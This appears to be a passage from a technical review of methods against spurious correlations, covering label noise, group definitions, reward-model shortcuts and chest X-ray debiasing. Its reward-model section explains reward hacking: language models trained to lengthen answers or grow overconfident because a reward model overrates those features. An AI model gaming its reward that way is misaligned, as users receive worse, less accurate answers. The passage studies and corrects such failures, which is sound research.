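Worst-group accuracy alone would not show that a model has exchanged one spurious feature for another, because it usually measures accuracy only on the images where neither feature matches. Li and colleagues recommend measuring the three gaps in the table separately, which requires labels for both features. If one of the first two gaps grows after training while the other shrinks, the model has probably made this exchange.

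A developer who suspects that a model relies on a feature, but has no labels for that feature, can add it to images and see whether the predictions change. Li and colleagues did this with ImageNet, after noticing that many training images of cartons had a watermark in Chinese, while none of the validation images of cartons did. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 48% of the validation images of cartons, compared with 76.1% of all validation images. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, but overall accuracy fell to 49.4%.

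A network trained on stylised images to reduce its reliance on texture gained even more on cartons (52 points). Its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, less than the standard network's, though it started from only 60.1%. So training against texture may have strengthened the link between watermarks and cartons, but it didn't clearly make the network more sensitive to watermarks in general.

### When labels are wrong

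A landbird on land that someone has labelled "waterbird" looks like a mistake to any first model that relies on the background. Suppose that the first model follows the background exactly, a share $\rho$ of the images is bias-aligned, and a share $\eta$ of all labels is wrong. The error set then contains the bias-conflicting images with correct labels and the bias-aligned images with wrong ones. (Bias-conflicting images with wrong labels stay out, because the wrong label agrees with the background.) The mislabelled share of the error set is

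$$\frac{\eta\rho}{\eta\rho + (1-\eta)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the result is:

| Wrong labels in the training set | Wrong labels in the error set |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 89% |

At a label noise rate of 10%, JTT would repeat about two mislabelled examples for every useful one. *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) warns that examples with high losses may be mislabelled, and uses a model's uncertainty to select examples instead. The model's prediction should be uncertain for an image without the usual spurious feature, but confident for a mislabelled image that is otherwise typical, even though that prediction disagrees with the label.

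Rare but valid examples also have high losses. A blurred photograph of a waterbird on water may end up in the error set even though its label is correct and its background is typical for waterbirds. Upweighting it does less harm than upweighting a mislabeled example, but it doesn't make the background less predictive of the label.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, avoid using losses or mistakes altogether. Optimal transport is the problem of finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, like moving piles of sand with as little work as possible. Their method, POTER, uses it to compare the training images with a small set of trusted ones:

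1. Take validation images with known groups and build a reference set, mostly or entirely from the bias-conflicting groups.
2. Run all the images through a pretrained network that has not trained on the task, and record their features.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution, where the cost is the squared distance between features.
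4. For each training image, compute a score $f_i$, which shows how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight.
5. Train a model once by ERM, giving image $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. The method compares a landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" with real waterbirds on land. Its features are far from theirs, so it gets a high score and a low weight. A typical waterbird on water also gets a low weight, because its background differs from that of the waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds without added noise, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 1.9 for waterbirds on water, and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where 1 means no reweighting.

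The next table gives worst-group accuracy after flipping some training labels at random. "Neighbour correction" first corrects each label using similar images, then retrains the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
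| Neighbour correction | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

These tests didn't include JTT, but AFR, which uses a closely related signal, lost almost 30 points on Waterbirds with only 10% noise. Group DRO lost 18 points even with group labels for every training image, because mislabelled images also raise a group's loss.

In a harder test, only labels in the rare groups were wrong. With 60% of those labels flipped on Waterbirds, neighbour correction scored 7.5% and POTER scored 78.3%. At that rate, most of a rare image's neighbours from its own group were also mislabelled, so using them to correct its label could make results worse.

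POTER's robustness depends on a clean, group-labelled validation set, and the Waterbirds validation set has unusually many bias-conflicting images. Jo and colleagues say the case where a group is missing from the validation set remains unsolved.

Label noise is probably the easiest of these failures to detect, because a person can look at the most heavily weighted examples. If 5% of the labels in a dataset like Waterbirds are wrong, a random sample of 50 images from the error set should contain about 25 wrong labels.

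### When one group is simply harder

A model can do worse on one group even when no feature is misleading and all groups are the same size. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) tests this with two groups of small photographs from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broad classes. In the easy group, a network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and in the hard group, medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun combined these into one task with two labels, each covering one broad class from each group. Both groups had the same number of images and the same balance of labels, so the group gave no information about the label.

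The network learned the easy group faster. It eventually classified every training image in both groups correctly, but its test accuracy on the hard group stayed lower. The gap was also larger than when Bell and Sagun trained a separate network on each group. They call this *difficulty amplification* and measure it with the ratio

$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde d}$$

where $d$ is the gap in accuracy under joint training and $\tilde d$ is the gap between separately trained models. For example, if separate models score 95% and 85% and a joint model scores 94% and 79%, the gap grows from 10 points to 15 and $k$ is 1.5. Bell and Sagun also found larger gaps than separate training would predict in two more realistic tasks, estimating age for people of different races and recognising household objects from homes with different incomes.

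In such a dataset, JTT's error set would contain many examples from the hard group. Giving them more weight might help, and Bell and Sagun report encouraging early results from oversampling and collecting more data. But the errors would not show that the first model had learned a spurious feature, or that removing some feature would close the gap.

Training a separate model on each group can help show whether a performance gap comes from a spurious correlation or from one group being harder to learn. If the gap remains, at least part of it comes from the group's difficulty. If it disappears, it came from training on the groups together, and the cause could be a spurious correlation. The test needs group labels and enough examples to train on each group, so it would be hard to run with the 56 waterbirds on land.

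Studying the data alone is unlikely to reveal the problem. Bell and Sagun found that the distance between two classes' average images explained only 6% of the variation in how hard the pair was for a network. The order of difficulty also differed between kinds of network. This is a reason to be cautious about using a very small first model, since the examples that are hard for it may not be hard for the second model.

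### When the groups miss the cause

Developers often notice that a model does worse for one sex or age group, then rebalance the data by that attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* shows why this can fail. In its experiments, a spurious feature $A$ matches the label $Y$ in 87.5% of training examples overall. A second attribute $S$ divides the data in half, and $A$ matches $Y$ in 95% of examples in one half and 80% in the other. A model that relies on $A$ will therefore have different accuracy in the two halves, although $S$ is not the cause.

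The paper tested group DRO and resampling on four datasets with different group definitions. The table gives the average results on balanced test data. The KL divergence measures how far the resampled training data is from the balanced test data, and is zero if they have the same mixture.

| Groups defined by | KL divergence after resampling | Accuracy in the worse half | Gap between the halves |
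|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| $S$ | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| $S$ and $Y$ | 0.527 | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| $A$ and $Y$ | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| $A$, $S$ and $Y$ | 0 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 0.527 | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Balancing by $S$ changes nothing because the two halves are already the same size, so the spurious correlation within each half stays the same. Balancing by $A$ and $Y$ removes the correlation, which also narrows the gap between the halves. Some of the gap remains because 80% of the bias-conflicting examples come from one half of the data. Balancing by $S$, $A$ and $Y$ together corrects this imbalance too.

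Grouping by $S$ made performance on the balanced test data worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments, which also included two methods that change the model instead of the weights. The average drops in the table are only about a point, well within the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the wrong groups don't help. JTT doesn't use groups in training, but a developer who tunes it for worst-group accuracy on the wrong groups may still choose the wrong stopping time and weight.

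A developer can check whether a group is only a stand-in for another cause by balancing the test data by the suspected cause and measuring the gap again. The paper's design follows a real case in which a model for reading chest X-rays did better for one sex. Resampling by sex didn't help. The model was using chest drains and heart monitor wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women. Once researchers balanced the test images for these devices, accuracy was the same for both sexes.

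If the cause is uncertain, defining groups by too many attributes is probably safer than defining them by too few. Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference in these experiments, even when the extra splits were random. Errors in up to about 10% of the group labels also did little harm. With half the labels wrong, groups based on $A$ and $Y$ still gave 74.1% accuracy in the worse half, compared with 70.5% for ERM.

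## Does the approach work for reward models and medical images?

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few benchmarks in which a classifier assigns one of two or three labels. Spurious features can do more harm in reward models, which shape how language models behave, and in models that analyze medical images.

### What happens when a reward model learns a shortcut

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another AI model has marked one answer as better. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the usual loss is

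$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is low when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly.

If the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, the language model learns to write longer answers, whether or not they are better. This is an example of *reward hacking*. An ordinary classifier only makes mistakes on the inputs it receives, but training with a reward model steers the language model towards the answers that the reward model overrates. Papers on this topic use the term *shortcut* for a spurious feature that a reward model relies on.

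The correlation behind a shortcut can be weak. According to figures from earlier work quoted in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the longer answer is chosen in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets, yet reward models trained on such data come to strongly favour length. A model that judged only by length would misclassify about 40% of preference pairs, far more than the small set of rare examples that a background-only model gets wrong on Waterbirds.

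### A first model that can't see the image

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest match to the two-model methods, for reward models that score answers to questions about images. These models should check each answer against the image, but they can often predict the preferred answer from the text alone.

The experiments used three preference datasets, each made in a different way. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V chose the better answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, so a model can treat unnecessary description as a sign of a bad answer without using the image.

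Li and colleagues trained one reward model normally and another with the images removed, then tested both on new pairs from the same dataset:

| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Trained and tested on text alone | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Trained with images, tested on text alone | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images throughout lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Length explains only a little of this small drop, because the text-only models stayed accurate on test pairs balanced for length.

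The text patterns didn't carry over to other datasets. Li and colleagues tested each normal model on the two datasets it hadn't trained on. Average accuracy over the six combinations was 68.1%, compared with 91.4% on the original datasets. The model trained on POVID scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

They then split each of these six test sets into pairs the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. The normal model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on the second group, with gaps from 14.2 to 57.5 points. Some of the gap may come from pairs that are ambiguous or hard for any model, but its size suggests the normal model was relying heavily on text.

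Their correction trains the text-only model and the main model side by side. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}$ is the main model's, the pair's weight in the main model's training is

$$\text{SFC} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

They call this the *shortcut-failure coefficient*. It has the same form as the weight in Learning from Failure, but uses a text-only model instead of one trained with generalised cross entropy. Pairs that the text-only model gets wrong therefore tend to get more weight.

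Li and colleagues also relate the weight to how much the image adds to the text. The text leaves some uncertainty, and the image removes a fraction $\rho$ of it. Once both models are well trained, the weight is roughly $1/(2-\rho)$, which is 0.5 if the image removes none of that uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it.

With these weights, the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over the six cross-dataset tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while its accuracy on the original datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The cross-dataset gains were smaller for the versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters, at 6.4 and 6.8 points.

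They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from a vision-language model. A normal reward model could make the answers worse. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, the score was 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when the normal model trained on RLHF-V chose the answers, and 44.5 when the corrected model chose them. With GPT-4o grading the answers, corrected models did better than normal ones in all nine combinations of training set and test.

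This case is favourable because the developers know that the shortcut is in the text and can remove the image completely. The first model then can't learn to compare the answer with the image, however long it trains, so nobody has to find the right point to stop training. The developers also don't have to know which text patterns are misleading. The weighting formula has no settings to tune, so validation doesn't need group labels.

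The input to a text-only reward model doesn't divide as cleanly, because length, tone and substance are all in the same words. Li and colleagues suggest using other restricted models as the first model, such as one given only the background of an image, but they don't test any.

### Correcting a bias that the developer describes

RM-Bench is a common test for shortcuts in text reward models. It has a better and a worse answer to each question, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In the Easy comparisons the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard ones the worse answer does. These correspond to bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, respectively. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models perform close to random guessing on the Hard comparisons.

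Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the weight of training pairs whose ranking depends on style. Before training, hand-written rules produce variants of each chosen answer with different formatting, wordiness or tone but the same content. During training, the method compares the original margin $m_i$, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, with the margin $m_{i,k}$ for each of the $K$ variants:

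$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m_i - m_{i,k}| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[m_{i,k}<0], \qquad w_i = \max(0.1,\; 1-s_i)$$

The second term, with strength $\mu$, adds a penalty when changing the style reverses the ranking. If the margin changes by 0.5 on average and the ranking never reverses, the pair gets half its usual weight.

Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons hardly changed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the smaller model still did no better than chance on the Hard comparisons, and much of the problem remained.

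DynaCF works best when it recalculates the weights often. With weights fixed before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the Hard comparisons, below the uncorrected model. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and more frequent updates gave steadily better results. On Waterbirds, frequent updates hurt JTT. This doesn't conflict with the DynaCF result, because JTT's fixed list comes from a first model that has already learned the spurious feature, whereas a reward model at the start of training hasn't yet learned to rank answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test weights from a fully trained first model, which would be the closest equivalent to JTT.

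Wang and colleagues let a benchmark describe the bias instead. Their method, called *patterning*, works as follows:

1. Train a reward model normally.
2. Sample many nearby settings of its parameters that still fit the training data well.
3. Across these samples, measure whether the loss on each training pair rises and falls with the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons in RM-Bench. This measurement is the pair's *susceptibility*.
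4. Choose a target $d\mu$ for how the three benchmark losses should change, and calculate new weights for the training pairs.
5. Train the reward model again with those weights.

In symbols, the susceptibility of benchmark loss $\phi_i$ to training pair $j$ and the pair's new weight are

$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big), \qquad \rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

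where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the losses on a pair and on the Hard comparisons tend to fall together, giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ finds the smallest change in weights that should reach the target, assuming that the losses respond in proportion.

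Wang and colleagues chose the target $(2, -1, -2)$, meaning they wanted a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. On a model with 9 billion parameters, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. About 5% of the pairs had negative weights, and the method swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

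The new weights also reduced Easy accuracy on safety questions that a model should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a much longer, helpful answer. The method had treated these pairs as examples of a preference for length and cut their average weight to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 removed about two thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on Hard. A more detailed target, with separate losses for each subject, also avoided most of the drop, but it reduced the gain on Hard from 14.2 points to 10.2.

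The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points on smaller and larger models from the same family, but by only 2.8 points on a model from another family, Llama. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The evaluation is somewhat circular because RM-Bench was used both to set the target and to measure the result. On a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the simpler target and 4.3 with the more detailed one.

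### When correcting one bias creates another

A better benchmark score doesn't guarantee better answers from the language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token (word fragment) in the answer. They ran the training four times with each of two penalty strengths and four times without a penalty.

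| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less factually accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

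Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Several features can raise the score, and when one no longer does, training relies more on the others. Image classifiers can likewise replace one spurious feature with another, as on UrbanCars. Length and confidence are also linked directly, because a length penalty discourages the qualifications that make an answer sound less certain.

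They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. They construct cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting language models. Every benchmark score is the same across these cases, but training improves the answers in some and makes them worse in others. This happens because a trained language model writes answers unlike those in the benchmark, and features that were correlated in the benchmark may not be correlated in the new answers.

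DynaCF's and patterning's accuracies on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are scores of this kind. Li and colleagues' best-of-64 test goes further because it grades the answers the reward model selects, but they don't report whether those answers became more confident or more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with all the necessary evidence. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, with at least two different starting models, and measuring the answers' length, confidence and flattery as well as their quality.

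### How much does the developer have to know?

Other methods require different amounts of knowledge about the shortcut. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, correct several shortcuts at once by penalising any correlation between the reward and listed features such as length and tone. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of what a reward model is responding to, then adds each suspected feature to rejected answers and trains the model to keep rejecting them.

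*UNMASK* (2026) searches the preference data itself. In RewardBench 2, it found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals were linked to which answer was preferred, without these features being specified in advance. This experiment covered only finding such links, not correcting for them.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only first model (Li and colleagues) | The knowledge that the shortcut is in the text | Which pairs the text gets wrong |
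| DynaCF | Rules for changing the style of an answer | Which pairs depend on style |
| Patterning | A benchmark that exposes the bias | Which pairs strengthen or weaken it |
| Length penalty (Lamparth and colleagues) | The feature to penalise | Nothing |
| Ye and colleagues | A list of features | Nothing about which features are spurious |
| *RewardExplainer* | Examples of the reward model's preferences | The features behind them |
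| *UNMASK* | Preference data | Features linked to the preferred answer |

None of these studies tests JTT's method on a text-only reward model, which would mean training a biased reward model and then giving more weight to the pairs it gets wrong. The label-noise problem from the previous section could be severe for reward models, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives some theoretical support for methods that aren't told what the shortcut is. It proves that the factors behind real preferences can be recovered from data even without a proxy for the spurious ones. Given the impossibility result in *ZIN*, this proof must depend on assumptions about how the data arose.

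The evidence for large language models in general is still indirect. Weak first models helped BERT classify sentence pairs, and Li and colleagues show that a restricted first model can improve a reward model built from a modern vision-language model. In both cases, each example has a correct label that the first model can get wrong. An open-ended answer has no single correct label, so it is less clear what would count as a mistake. The experiments on reward models also only go up to 27 billion parameters, and they don't show that upweighting a first model's mistakes removes unknown shortcuts from a language model's own answers.

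### Chest X-rays that reveal their source

Medical images are a more direct application, because a diagnosis is a label and a hospital's equipment or procedures can easily leave traces in the image. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists cases in which models used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung and the identity of the scanner as a sign of hip fracture. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes skin photographs in which plasters appear mostly beside harmless growths. A model that learned this association could classify a melanoma as harmless because there was a plaster next to it.

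Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, built a dataset with a strong shortcut of this kind. They combined 5,000 pneumonia X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection with 5,000 healthy X-rays from the NIH collection, then added a small number of healthy X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and pneumonia X-rays from NIH. In the most extreme version, the source matched the diagnosis in 99% of images. A network trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using the diagnosis, so the source was the easier feature to learn.

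Their method trains a first model with generalised cross entropy and uses its output to guess each image's source, $b$. It then trains a second model whose probability for diagnosis $j$ is

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{p(y=j\mid b)\,e^{\eta_j}}{\sum_i p(y=i\mid b)\,e^{\eta_i}}$$

where $\eta_j$ is the model's own score and $p(y=j\mid b)$ is the share of training images from that source with that diagnosis. At 99%, this gives pneumonia a head start of $\log(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6, on images that appear to come from MIMIC-CXR. Since the formula already accounts for the source, the model gains little by learning it. This resembles a product of experts, and the second model likewise makes its final predictions without the extra term.

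Luo and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for the 99% version:

| Method | Bias-aligned images | Bias-conflicting images | Images from a third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.0% | 4.9% | 60.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.5% | 64.4% | 73.9% |
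| Luo and colleagues | 72.4% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| Group DRO, true sources | 74.3% | 85.2% | 89.9% |

An AUC of 4.9% means that the ordinary model nearly always ranked healthy patients from MIMIC-CXR above pneumonia patients from NIH. The last column matters most for a hospital because it measures performance on data from somewhere new. The correction improved the score there by 18 points, and true source labels would have added another 11. When the source matched the diagnosis in 95% of images, Learning from Failure, which also works without source labels, scored 88.6% on the third collection, compared with 82.7% for the new method.

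The same paper reports results on a collapsed-lung dataset in which sex correlated with the diagnosis. The average AUC over bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images rose by only 0.3 points in one version and 1.3 in the other. Even group DRO gained less than 2 points, so there was little bias to correct.

### Seven medical biases

In *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of bias. Their first model is an ensemble of classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data with generalised cross entropy. The second model learns to agree with the ensemble where the ensemble is right and disagree where it is wrong. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one, so $\lambda$, which controls the strength of disagreement, acts much like JTT's extra weight. The chosen values of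 $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 300 across datasets.

The table shows AUC over all the test images. The last row averages the seven scenarios.

| Target and spurious feature | Ordinary training | JTT | Ensemble method | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, source (99%) | 59.2% | 64.4% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| Pneumonia, source (95%) | 67.1% | 71.8% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| Pneumonia, source (90%) | 69.8% | 76.3% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
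| Collapsed lung, sex (mostly male cases) | 83.8% | 83.2% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Collapsed lung, sex (mostly female cases) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 84.4% |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 81.4% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Heart disease, age | 72.4% | 71.3% | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| Average | 73.8% | 76.1% | 80.4% | 79.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the three source-biased datasets, where the ensemble method gained an average of 13.7 points over ordinary training, compared with 1.3 on the other four. JTT's AUC on bias-conflicting images was only 19.5% in the 99% version, where the source correlation was strongest.

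The chest drain is the more realistic test because treatment creates the correlation. When the patients with a collapsed lung had no drain, AUC was 75.3% with ordinary training and 77.0% with the ensemble method, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A diagnosis would be most useful for these patients, since nobody has treated them yet.

In the heart disease dataset, age is probably not spurious. Older people have a higher risk, so a model that didn't use age would lose useful information.

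The ensemble method needs no bias labels during training, but Luo and colleagues assume that the developer knows a bias exists. Most of their validation sets also contain equal numbers of each group, which a hospital could arrange only if it already knew what the groups were.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) looks for hidden subgroups in retinal, skin and chest images when records of age, sex or equipment are missing. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) instead tests for a known shortcut, the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient. It generates a version of each image as if taken from the other direction and checks whether the model's diagnosis changes. This test revealed reliance on the shortcut that measuring accuracy alone had missed. Adding the generated images to the training data reduced this reliance without making the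 model worse at detecting fluid around the lungs.
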